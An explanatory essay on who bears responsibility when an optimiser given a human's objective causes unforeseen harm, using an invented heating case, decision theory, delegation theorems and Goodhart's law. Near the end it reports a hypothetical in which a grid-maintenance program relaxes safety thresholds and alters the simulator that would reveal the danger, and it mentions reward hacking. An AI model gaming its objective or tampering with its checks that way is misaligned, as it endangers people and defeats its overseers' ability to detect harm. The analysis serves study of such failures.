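# Who is responsible when an automated optimiser given a human's objective produces an unforeseen outcome

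## What is delegated, who is involved and what "responsible" means

An automated optimiser is a system that searches through possible actions for the ones that score best on an objective somebody has given it. Navigation software looks for a fast route, bidding programs buy advertising space, and software agents that run on language models take a goal in words and work out the steps themselves. Law and ethics have long had answers for older forms of delegation, such as when an employee makes a mistake or a contractor cuts corners. Those answers are harder to apply to optimisers, because an optimiser can choose a course of action that nobody involved had considered. It can then cause harm even though nothing malfunctioned and nobody intended harm. Philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about who should answer for it. Some of the disagreement is about morals and law, and some is about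 what the person who set the objective expected to happen, which is harder to determine than it seems.

### Instructions and objectives

An instruction names an action, such as "switch the boiler off at ten", while an objective names a result or a quantity to raise or lower, such as "keep the bill low". *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that objectives specify desired outcomes and instructions communicate actions or requirements.

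*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) formally models how people teach machines through language, and distinguishes precisely between instructions and descriptions. An instruction is a "partial policy", which fixes what to do in some situations and leaves the others open. A listener who takes instructions literally carries out the named action where it is available and otherwise picks at random. A description gives part of the reward function, the formula that scores outcomes, such as the fact that blue things are worth minus two points. The listener rules out every candidate formula that conflicts with the description and chooses an action based on those that remain.

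An objective delegates more than a description does, because it hands over the whole scoring rule. Let A be the set of actions open to the system and R(x) the score of an outcome x. The delegator, the person or organisation that sets the objective and gives up control, supplies R. The optimiser then looks for the action a in A with the highest expected score E[R(x) | a], the average score of the outcomes a might lead to, weighted by their probability. The delegator never picks a. UNCITRAL (2025), the UN's trade-law commission, likewise remarks that AI systems act to achieve predefined objectives and do not simply perform predefined actions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this arrangement the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objectives and the machine does the rest. He traces the idea to Aristotle's remark that "we deliberate not about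 ends, but about means". In Aristotle, though, the same person has the end and looks for the means, whereas here the delegator sets the end and the optimiser looks for the means.

How far it separates them varies. A thermostat set to 19°C also has an objective, but it can only turn the boiler on or off, and its owner knows both options. In *When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?*, the pseudonymous StrivingForLegibility (2023) divides any optimisation into a search process, a domain of candidate solutions and a metric that scores them, and argues that delegation is safe when people understand all three well enough. A statistician who asks a program for the straight line that best fits some data knows that the answer will be a straight line. But in a building's heating system, ten valves that can each be open or shut in each hour of a day allow 2^240 schedules. That number has 73 digits, so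 nobody reads through all the schedules beforehand. The delegator can shrink the domain by adding limits, such as a minimum temperature, but people tend to add limits against dangers they have thought of.

The metric also causes trouble because it is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the delegator wants. StrivingForLegibility compares optimisation with paying for results, as when a country with too many cobras offers money for dead ones and some people start breeding cobras. If the government had hired hunters and told them where to hunt, it would have chosen the means itself, but it would have needed to know much more about hunting cobras.

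### A heating optimiser

The following case is invented, and its figures stay fixed from here on. A building manager faces an energy bill of £20,000. She buys a heating optimiser and tells it to make the bill as small as possible. Before handing over control she considers what might happen and settles on three possibilities: a 70% chance of saving £3,000, a 25% chance of saving nothing, and a 5% chance of losing £1,000 through tenants' complaints. Those probabilities are her expected distribution. Its average is

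0.70 × £3,000 + 0.25 × £0 − 0.05 × £1,000 = £2,050.

Tenants in the occupied flats want to be warm. Heating the empty flats adds to the bill without improving anything else the objective includes, so the optimiser lets them go cold. A pipe freezes, and the resulting flood does £20,000 of damage to a neighbour's flat. The optimiser has not malfunctioned, because leaving the empty flats cold was a good solution to the problem the manager had set.

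The flood can happen alongside any of her three outcomes, so its probability is not part of the 100% she divided among them. Informed engineers would have put the chance of a flood at 4% without a minimum temperature and 0.5% with one. The minimum would have cost £200 in lost savings. Under manual control the chance is 1%, since pipes can still freeze.

| Arrangement | Manager's average saving | Chance of flood | Average flood damage | Saving minus damage |
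|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | £0 | 1% | £200 | −£200 |
| Optimiser, no minimum temperature | £2,050 | 4% | £800 | £1,250 |
| Optimiser with minimum temperature | £1,850 | 0.5% | £100 | £1,750 |

Subtracting the averages is valid even if floods and savings tend to occur together, as they probably do, because the cold flats produce part of the saving. On these figures, the minimum temperature is well worth having, since it costs £200 and removes £700 of average damage. Even without the minimum, delegating is better than manual control if everyone's gains and losses are simply added together. But the manager receives the saving, while the neighbour bears the extra £600 of average damage unless someone compensates them.

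The manager is the delegator, or what economists would call the principal. The maker is whoever designed, trained or sold the optimiser, and may include a company, its suppliers and several hundred employees. The neighbour is a third party, someone who took no part in the delegation but is affected by it. The tenants are also third parties, although the manager took their complaints into account because complaints would cost her money.

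The economic theory of principals and agents fits this case only in part. It assumes that the agent has its own interests, so the principal's problem is to set the right incentives. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) keep the theory's structure but replace that assumption with the possibility that an AI agent has dispositions that diverge from what the principal specified. They also point out that delegating to a human conveys things nobody writes down. A caretaker who hears "get the bill down" has worked in buildings before and can ask what the manager means. Most caretakers would leave some heat on in January so the pipes don't freeze. An optimiser whose only objective is to minimise the bill gives no weight to burst pipes, even if its software contains facts about them.

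### Four senses of "responsible"

Saying that the manager is responsible for the flood may mean that she caused it, deserves blame for it, owes the neighbour an explanation, or owes the neighbour money. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, sort the meanings slightly differently, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Keeping the pipes from freezing may well be part of a building manager's job, but that duty exists before any flood and does not by itself settle who is answerable after one.

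Causing an outcome is the least demanding of the four. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. For the flood, such a set might contain the frost, the water in the pipe, the cold flat, the optimiser's schedule, the manager's objective and the maker's decision to sell a product without a default minimum. Each of these counts as a cause. An investigator who wants to prevent the next flood needs the whole list, but it does not show who is to blame.

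Porter and colleagues set more conditions for blame, which a person deserves only if she caused the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Nobody forced the manager to buy the optimiser, but it is much less clear what she could have foreseen. Porter and colleagues hold that the optimiser itself can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot bear blame or legal liability, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose not to act as it does. Some philosophers dispute the reason, but the conclusion is the usual one.

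Baum and colleagues distinguish owing an explanation from deserving blame. In their sense, a person is answerable if someone with the right standing can demand reasons from them, and the neighbour with the wet ceiling surely has that standing. The manager might justify what she did by arguing that her settings were right and the risk was worth running. Or she might offer an excuse, conceding that she should have set a minimum temperature but saying that she could not reasonably have known. If either reply succeeds, she has answered and escapes blame. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses a more institutional notion, accountability, in which a forum such as a regulator may question and judge the actor, who may face consequences.

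Porter and colleagues hold that a person is the author of an outcome, in the sense that entitles others to ask her for reasons, only if she could reasonably have foreseen it. But Baum and colleagues hold that a delegator can owe an account even of a harm she could not have foreseen, as long as her role obliged her to guard against it.

Compensation follows legal rules that match the other three senses of responsibility only loosely. In negligence, the most common basis for such claims in English-speaking countries, the neighbour would have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the duty covers. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay whether or not they were careless, so the neighbour need not show a breach. The causation requirement can also be relaxed. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a precondition of liability,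 while *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, notes that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The standard case is an employer who pays for an employee's wrong. The two positions are compatible if the law requires only that someone the payer answers for caused the harm.

The four can therefore fall on four different parties. Suppose an engineer at the maker's firm removed a frost warning to meet a deadline, and a court found this negligent. The optimiser's schedule was one of many causes of the flood. The engineer deserves the blame. The manager, who chose the product and set the objective, still owes the neighbour an explanation of what was happening in her building. The engineer's employer pays. People seem to accept splits of this kind. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research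 in which respondents held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines but expected the developers to pay more.

The senses also differ in whether what one party owes reduces what another owes. Baum and colleagues argue that responsibility "is not a pie". The manager and the maker can each owe the neighbour a full explanation. Compensation, however, is limited to the £20,000 of damage however many people are liable, so if the maker pays £15,000, £5,000 remains to be paid.

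### Risk, uncertainty and unawareness

Blame depends on what the manager foresaw or should have foreseen, so it matters how she failed to foresee the flood. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past records. Under uncertainty they do not, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to any such group. Someone who rolls a fair die faces risk, because each face has a probability of one in six. Someone who opens the first restaurant of its kind in a town faces uncertainty. She knows it may fail, but she has no record of similar restaurants from which to estimate how likely that is. Many economists now call this second condition ambiguity.

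A family that has never heard of radon, a radioactive gas that can seep into houses from the ground, has no opinion about how likely it is. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. People facing risk or ambiguity have thought of all the relevant possibilities, and the two conditions differ in whether people can assign probabilities to them. Under unawareness, some possibilities are missing altogether. Economists and computer scientists have built formal theories of unawareness. The manager can know that something she has not thought of may go wrong, but she cannot know that she has failed to think of frozen pipes, because knowing that would require thinking of them. Nobody else can find out by asking her, because the question "Did you consider that a pipe might freeze?" makes her think of it, and any probability she then gives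 is one she did not have before.

The same event can fall under different headings for different people. The informed engineers treat the flood as a risk with a 4% probability. If the manager had thought of it but had no idea how often pipes freeze under this sort of control, it would have been an uncertainty for her. In the example it was neither for her, because she had divided all her probability among three outcomes that did not include the flood.

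Knight mentioned this third condition in one sentence about occurrences so unexpected by anyone as "hardly to be brought under the category of an error in judgment". That description would excuse the manager, but it does not fit her case. She did not expect the flood, but people with ordinary expertise could have told her about it, and setting a minimum temperature would have cost £200.

### The two questions

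It is unclear what the manager expected when she handed over the heating. She had three outcomes and an average of £2,050, but the optimiser was choosing among schedules she had never looked at, so her figures may have described only her own idea of its behaviour. A better-informed set of figures, with a 4% chance of the flood, may not count as her expectation in any sense.

The manager, the maker, both or nobody may be responsible for the flood, and the answer may differ depending on whether "responsible" means being to blame, having to explain what happened or having to pay the £20,000. It also depends on what was expected, though more in some of these senses than in others. If blame requires foresight, someone has to establish what the manager foresaw or ought to have foreseen. Under a rule of strict liability, she could have to pay whether or not she could have foreseen the flood.

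## The view that the delegator has a definite distribution over outcomes

On one view, the manager's own choices determine what she expected. She preferred handing the decision to an optimiser over the alternatives, and if her preferences are consistent enough, they fix a probability for every outcome she has considered. She need not have written these probabilities down, because an observer could work them out by offering her further choices. This view rests on subjective expected utility theory, which ranks options by the average value of their possible results, weighted by the chooser's own probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, though it has several rivals.

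### How choices reveal probabilities

The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the argument in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage proved a fuller version in 1954. Suppose the manager can choose between winning £100 if the optimiser saves her £3,000 and winning £100 if a coin lands heads. The prize is the same, so if she picks the first bet, she presumably thinks the saving is more likely than heads. Now suppose a draw from 100 tickets replaces the coin, and the number of winning tickets varies. If she prefers the bet on the saving when 60 tickets win, prefers the draw when 80 win, and has no preference when 70 win, her probability for the saving is 70%.

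Her answers fit a single set of probabilities only if they are consistent, and Savage's axioms define what that requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out these axioms. Savage treated each option, or "act", as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. The manager must be able to rank any two acts, and her ranking must not run in a circle. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect which act she prefers, which is Savage's "sure-thing principle". How much she wants an outcome must not depend on the state in which she gets it, and the size of the prize must not change which event she would rather bet on. The other two conditions are technical. She must prefer some acts to others, and the states must divide finely enough (by repeated coin tosses, say) that a sufficiently small chance of even a terrible outcome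 would not reverse her preference between two acts.

Savage proved that anyone who meets all these conditions has exactly one probability function P, together with a utility function u whose only arbitrary features are its zero point and its unit. She always prefers the act f with the higher value of

U(f) = Σ_s P(s) × u(f(s)).

Here f(s) is the outcome of the act in state s, u(f(s)) is how much she wants that outcome, P(s) is her probability for that state, and Σ_s sums over all states. Handing the heating to an optimiser is also an act, so the same probabilities apply to it.

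The best-known reason for accepting such conditions is that people who break them can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose a manager swaps heating contract A for B, then B for C, and then pays £10 to swap C for A. She now has her original contract and £10 less, and she can lose another £10 each time someone offers her the same trades.

The theory doesn't require people to reason in this way, and hardly anyone does. An encyclopedia article also entitled *Decision Theory* explains that rational people act as if they maximised expected utility, and may not have the concept. The method also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are any good. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* separates measuring degrees of belief from justifying claims about what rational beliefs are like, and the bets only measure. A manager who gave frozen pipes a probability of one in a million could bet consistently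 and still be badly wrong.

We can also infer much less than a whole distribution from a single decision to delegate. Suppose the manager counts the neighbour's losses as her own. Delegating without a minimum temperature is then better than manual control if she expects it to add less than £2,050 in flood damage, which is 10.25% of the £20,000 damage from a flood. So her choice shows only that she thought the optimiser would add less than 10.25 percentage points to the chance of a flood. The engineers' figure is three points, so preferring delegation to manual control is consistent with agreeing with them.

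Setting a minimum temperature costs £200, or 1% of £20,000, so leaving it out makes sense only if she thought it would lower the chance of a flood by less than one percentage point. The engineers put the reduction at 3.5 points. She may have underestimated the risk, cared little about the neighbour's ceiling, or never thought of setting a minimum. We would have to offer her further bets to tell whether she thought the risk was low or cared little about the damage. The claim that she had a definite distribution therefore depends on all the choices she would have made, most of which nobody ever offered her.

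### The distribution written out

With an optimiser, the outcome depends both on the world and on what the optimiser does in it. The expected distribution can take account of both:

P(o) = Σ_s Σ_b P(s, b) × P(o | s, b).

Here o is an outcome, such as a flood; s is the state of the world, meaning everything relevant that no one controls, such as a hard frost; and b is the optimiser's behaviour, such as leaving the empty flats unheated. P(s, b) is the probability that s and b occur together, and P(o | s, b) is the probability of o if they do. The two summation signs mean that the delegator adds up the results for every combination of state and behaviour.

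Suppose the engineers reach their 4% as follows. The chance of a hard frost is 20%. If one comes, there is a 75% chance that the optimiser leaves the empty flats cold, and a 25% chance that it happens to keep some heat on. A pipe bursts and floods the neighbour in 25% of frosts with cold flats and in 5% of frosts with some heat. Without a frost no pipe freezes. The chance of a flood is then

0.20 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0375 + 0.0025 = 0.04.

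Nearly all the risk comes from the first term, in which the optimiser does something a caretaker probably would not. Setting a minimum temperature removes that term. If the minimum also keeps the flats warm enough to cut the chance of a burst in each frost to 2.5%, the total risk falls to 0.20 × 0.025, or 0.5%.

The manager's own distribution did not include the flood. Subtracting the engineers' flood risk lowers her average gain from £2,050 to £1,250, compared with £1,750 if she had set a minimum temperature. Across a hundred such buildings without minimum temperatures, managers would save £205,000 in total, and about four neighbours would suffer floods, at a cost of £80,000. With minimum temperatures, the managers would save £185,000, and about one building in two hundred would have a flood. Delegating was a good bet even though the flood happened, but setting a minimum would have made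 it a better one. Some philosophers also measure blame by the risk a person took in this sense.

Savage's theory fits the formula only if the states are redefined, because its sure-thing principle is reasonable only when the manager's choice does not affect how likely the states are. "The empty flats go cold" cannot be a state, since her choice of objective makes it more or less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a smoker deciding whether to quit. The states can include how the smoker's body tends to react to smoke, but not how long she will live, since quitting may change that. Similarly, the manager has to include the optimiser's dispositions in the states. She would need a probability that this optimiser *would* let empty flats go cold if its only objective were a low bill, whether or not she ever gives it that objective.

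The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory avoids this step because it makes every probability conditional on the act. The manager can ask directly how likely a flood is if she delegates and how likely it is if she doesn't. But in this version, preferences no longer fix a single distribution. Under the conditions of the theory's main theorem, proved by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, two probability functions can fit all of a person's preferences yet disagree about which of two events is more likely. Adding conditions on which events the person judges more likely than others restores a unique distribution. That distribution no longer comes from her choices alone, however, which weakens the claim that choosing to delegate reveals probabilities.

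### When it makes sense to let an agent decide

If both parties have definite probabilities and values, we can work out exactly when one should decide for the other. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) does this for AI systems. In the paper's model, the principal weighs an agent's accuracy (how good its beliefs are), value alignment (how closely its objectives match hers) and reach (which options and problems are open to it). She may be unsure about all three.

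They begin with an agent that shares the principal's values and has the same options, so only their beliefs differ. Suppose there are two possible states, a and b, and the principal gives each a probability of 50%. When the true state is a, the agent gives it a probability of 80%, and when the true state is b, the agent gives it 90%. One bet wins 1 in state a and loses 1 in state b, and the other does the reverse. If the principal chooses a bet herself, she expects to average zero. The agent is never certain which state it is in, but it always considers the true state more likely, so it always picks the winning bet. The principal therefore expects to gain 1 by delegating.

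In that example she would be right to delegate any decision that turned on the two states. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, compare this to giving someone power of attorney, and they found the exact condition for it, which they call total trust:

E_π[X | E(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

E(X) is the agent's estimate of X, and E_π is the principal's own estimate, which she makes here after learning that the agent's is at least t. If the manager learns that the optimiser's estimate of a schedule's savings is at least £3,000, total trust requires her to expect savings of at least £3,000 too. It does not require her to adopt the optimiser's exact figure.

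Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal with the same values as the agent is willing to delegate every decision if and only if she totally trusts the agent. Herrmann and colleagues restate this as their Theorem 3.2. An example shows why delegating every decision requires total trust. Suppose the manager would expect only £2,500 on learning of the optimiser's £3,000 estimate, and the optimiser must choose between that schedule and a fixed payment of £2,999.99. It chooses the schedule whenever its estimate is £3,000 or more. In those cases she thinks it has given up almost £3,000 for £2,500, so she should make this decision herself. Dorst and colleagues also showed that total trust amounts to expecting the agent's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

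Differences in values make the condition far stricter. By Theorem 3.4 in Herrmann and colleagues, the principal should be willing to delegate every decision only if the agent shares every strict preference she would have after learning exactly what it believed and wanted. Suppose she would then prefer to keep some heat on in the empty flats, but the optimiser would turn it off. Somebody could devise a choice between two options that differ only when the optimiser has those beliefs and values, in which case one provides heat and the other does not. The optimiser would pick the option she considers worse, and nothing elsewhere would make up for it, so a single disagreement is enough to rule out delegating every decision. The proof assumes that options can be combined in this way, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, that it may choose either option when indifferent, and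 that the principal could get at least one better and one worse consequence for certain.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment, but their theorem applies only when the range of decisions is very wide. The heating optimiser falls well short of that standard because its objective gives no weight to burst pipes. However, nobody asked it to run the whole building, and the manager could have narrowed its range of decisions further by setting the minimum temperature.

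Even a badly calibrated agent can be worth having for a narrow class of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a bet that pays $1 if it rains, offered at various prices. The principal puts the chance of rain at 50%. Her forecaster will put it at either 60% or 40%, and she considers him far too cautious, so she would be sure of rain if he said 60% and sure of a dry day if he said 40%. If the bet costs 50 cents, he buys it only when it will rain. At 30 cents he buys it whatever his forecast, and at 90 cents he never does, just as she would have done without him. She can therefore let him decide at any price, even though they would still disagree about some bets. If she heard him say 60%, for example, she would gladly pay 90 cents. *Local trust*, a blog post on the same theory, points out that combining an expert's opinion with one's own can be better than handing over the decision. The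 manager could never have read all 2^240 candidate schedules, but she might likewise have asked to read the one the optimiser chose before it ran.

In two further examples, Alice can open a sealed box and gain or lose the sum inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. Her expert, Bob, first learns one sum that is not in the box, but he doesn't share her values. In the first example, the possible sums are −5, 3 and 8, all equally likely, and Bob values opening the box either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. In the second, they are −$400, $25, $100 and $225, and Bob values each sum at the square root of its size, with a minus sign for losses, so the possible loss of $400 worries him less than it should. The table shows Alice's average payoff before any fee. It includes an expert with Bob's information and Alice's values, to separate the effect of accuracy from that of misalignment.

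| Possible sums | Alice decides | Expert with Alice's values | Bob, with his own values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, 3, 8 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 1.92 |
| −$400, $25, $100, $225 | $0 | $29.17 | $22.92 |

With the first box, Alice would gain 0.33 from Bob's information but lose 0.42 because of his odd values, so she should decide for herself. With the second box, misalignment costs her $6.25, but Bob still brings in far more than she could earn alone. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate even if she pays him a $50 fee. Averaged over their own list of cases, however, she loses about $2 after the fee. Delegating despite the misalignment can still be worthwhile, but Bob would have to charge less.

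Reach matters because an agent with more options faces different problems. In another example Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice can open only three boxes and Bob can open five. She averages 0.67 and he averages 1.90, because the two extra boxes contain no losses. If the worst of Bob's options is better for Alice than the best of hers, she should delegate to him even if he wants her to do as badly as possible. Greater reach can also make the outcome much worse, and Herrmann and colleagues mention manipulation as an option that an AI system may have and its principal may lack. The heating optimiser can tune every valve by the hour, while a caretaker can adjust only a few radiators on his rounds. The optimiser therefore saves more, but it is also more likely to leave an empty flat freezing all night.

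### What the assumptions buy

Herrmann and colleagues assume that principal and agent are both Bayesian, meaning each has probabilities over a listed set of states, updates them on evidence and maximises expected utility. They concede that this rarely holds, especially for neural networks. The formula for the expected distribution requires less, because the manager needs probabilities for what the optimiser will do, but the optimiser need not be Bayesian. The calculation would be the same if the optimiser were a set of fixed rules or a faulty random number generator.

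The delegator can obtain those probabilities much more easily if she assumes that the optimiser is Bayesian. If she knows the probabilities it uses and what it maximises, she can work out how it will behave in every state, including states in which nobody has run it. Otherwise she needs records of how it behaved in similar situations, and a new product may have none. The assumption is fairly safe for a program that minimises an explicit formula for the heating bill, but less obviously so for software agents that run on language models.

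Recent tests partly support this view. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that, for the most capable models, a single hidden set of beliefs was enough to reconstruct behaviour across 16 prompts, with scores above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probabilities these models stated were also fairly good measures of those beliefs. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility rankings to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes. The rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices on average, although the same paper reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found preferences stable enough to summarise in one number for risk aversion. Further training could set that number precisely, which matters to a delegator because a model's original attitude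 to risk may not suit her task.

These results cover particular kinds of choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes models that look rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and warns against treating such tests as proof of a stable utility function. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) notes that a model can make the choices a Bayesian would make without doing any Bayesian calculation, since many different beliefs lead to the same choice. This hardly matters for predicting familiar cases, but two systems that agree in every test may choose differently in the first hard frost, when the manager most needs the prediction. A looser model of choice may work better. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes one that allows for random variation, and argues that a system can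 usefully count as having beliefs even if it never exactly maximises anything.

Herrmann and colleagues defend their assumption partly by arguing that real systems can only be harder to delegate to. If even a transparent, perfectly rational agent needs near-perfect alignment before anyone should trust it with everything, an opaque one surely needs at least as much. This argument supports the negative result well, but it gives much less support to the finding that limited delegation can be worthwhile, because Alice could calculate her $22.92 only by knowing exactly how Bob would choose.

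The delegator may not be Bayesian either. In the 1950s Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that many people answer in a way no utility function can match. They prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, which should make no difference according to the sure-thing principle. Those who regard these people as irrational can still say what their probabilities would be if they corrected their preferences. But those would be the probabilities of an improved version of the manager, and her actual decision to delegate does not reveal them.

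More practically, listing the states gives every arrangement a single figure. That is how the minimum temperature comes out £500 ahead, and how someone can show that the manager misjudged the chance of a flood by four percentage points, whatever happened afterwards. But the calculation is only as complete as the list, and Savage intended his theory for "small worlds" whose states people can list in advance.

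## The view that the distribution is only partly defined

Savage explained small worlds with two proverbs. Following "look before you leap" means considering every possible state and outcome before deciding, which he thought nobody could do even when planning a picnic or playing chess. People who follow "cross that bridge when you come to it" leave most of the detail for later, so each state on their list stands for many finer ones. Each of the manager's three outcomes also stands for many finer ones. "Saving £3,000", for example, covers winters in which the neighbour's ceiling stays dry and winters in which it comes down.

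A delegator may therefore have real probabilities for some matters, such as the size of the bill, and none for others. This is more plausible for an optimiser than for a roulette wheel, because all the wheel's possible results are marked on it.

### Predicting the result but not the moves

Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win and would usually succeed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, whose editor had told him that nobody could write a story about a superhumanly intelligent person. *Vingean uncertainty* describes people becoming less sure of what a capable program will do and more sure of the outcome. *Belief in Intelligence* gives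 the example of a passenger whose friend is driving them to the airport through an unfamiliar city, and who can't predict the turns but expects to arrive.

Chess players mostly care about the result. Somebody who has bet that Deep Blue will still have its queen at the end learns very little from knowing that it will win. The manager is in a similar position, because she cares about more than the bill. She could reasonably expect a lower bill, since the optimiser searches for one, but she could infer little from this about the temperature in any one flat. The little she could infer was worrying, because one easy way to get a very low bill is to leave flats cold.

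A forecast of the individual moves would not have helped much either. *Vingean uncertainty* describes a person who gives probabilities for Deep Blue's next move at every turn, and a program called RandomBlue that draws its moves at random from those probabilities. Her forecasts for the two programs are identical at each turn, but she expects Deep Blue to play far better. She can believe both things because she can't work out everything her probabilities imply.

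The heating example has a simpler version of this gap. Suppose one valve serves an empty flat, and the manager gives it a 50% chance of being open in any particular hour. A program that tossed a coin every hour would match her forecast for each hour, but would leave the flat unheated for a whole day only about once in 17 million days. The engineers estimate a 75% chance that the optimiser will leave the empty flats cold during a hard frost. Its hourly decisions are not independent, because it shuts the valve at three in the morning for the same reason that it shut it at two. To calculate the chance of a flood, the manager needed probabilities for whole schedules, which she could not work out from separate forecasts for each hour.

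Surprises also mean different things in the two cases. An odd move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while an odd move by Deep Blue is probably better than the move people expected. If the manager had noticed that one flat had been without heat for two days, she could have inferred that the bill was falling, but not that this was good for the building.

### What the objective leaves out

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control. *Robust Delegation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), divides the failures now grouped under Goodhart's law into four kinds. Picking the option with the highest score can mean picking the one whose score was most inflated by chance error. A search can find options outside the range in which the proxy used to work. The proxy may never have caused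 the thing people wanted, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. And other agents may manipulate the proxy, as the cobra breeders did.

The cold flats are mainly an example of a search that leaves the familiar range. Under a caretaker, a low bill is a fairly good sign that the building is well run, with sound insulation and no leaks. The optimiser can produce lower bills than any caretaker did, using methods no caretaker used, and those bills no longer show that the building is in good order.

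*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a numerical example of this. A system can give three answers to a question. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before optimisation, the system gives each of the first two answers 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Someone who checked a few answers would probably see only the first two and find that the proxy ranked them correctly. An optimiser that maximised the proxy would give the worst answer every time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same process in current AI models, where strong optimisation leads to kinds of output that were rare in the data used to build the proxy.

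In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when omitting something from an objective must do harm. In their model, the world has L attributes that a person values, and her utility U rises with each of them. Each attribute has a minimum. Resources are limited, so a state s of the world is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the robot keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

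Under their first theorem, if a robot eventually settles on one state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum, because any amount above that uses resources the robot could move to an attribute in the proxy. The minimum may still be tolerable.

The second theorem covers the disasters. If, for every level of utility u, the possible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set, then optimising any such proxy eventually pushes utility down to any chosen level or below, however low, as long as at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is unbounded for some u, some proxy escapes this result. Loosely, the condition is that moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this condition holds, given some technical assumptions, if people care less and less about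 extra amounts of what they already have plenty of.

Their illustration is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the website starts there and then maximises only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero. The proxy, which is the sum of revenue and engagement, rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

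In the manager's building, warmth in the empty flats is an omitted attribute, and the flats can get roughly as cold as the air outdoors. In a mild winter, the optimiser can let them get that cold and no pipes burst. In a hard frost, that temperature is below freezing. Setting a minimum temperature raises the lowest temperature the flats can reach, which is why it works so well for £200. Unlike the losses in the second theorem, the losses here are also limited, because the optimiser controls ten valves and the frost eventually ends.

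Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the problem. If the robot can keep every omitted attribute unchanged, increasing a suitable proxy also increases utility. Alternatively, the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals, always including the attributes she cares about most at the time. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often she revises the proxy. A manager who checked the flats every week would do so often enough for tenants' complaints, but not for frozen pipes, because a pipe can freeze overnight.

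In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reached a stronger conclusion about very capable systems that maximise a fixed objective defined by outcomes. In their example, a program maintains an electricity grid's software and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the program relaxes the safety thresholds that trigger them, and then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger. Someone who thought of either step could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many such steps to forbid in advance.

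Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a safe objective must contain. The bound is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer must specify, multiplied by a term that grows with the difficulty of picking one out. The designer must specify many because most will turn out to be unattainable. For the grid, they suggest terabytes per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is teaches the system nothing about the others, or only about others in the same group. People generalise much better than that. Someone who knows that frozen pipes burst doesn't need to learn it again for each flat. Marklund and colleagues think that generalising would not help enough, but they leave a full treatment to later work. They also prove that even a little information about what people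 want can let a less capable optimiser improve on doing nothing, so the result doesn't count against a modest heating program.

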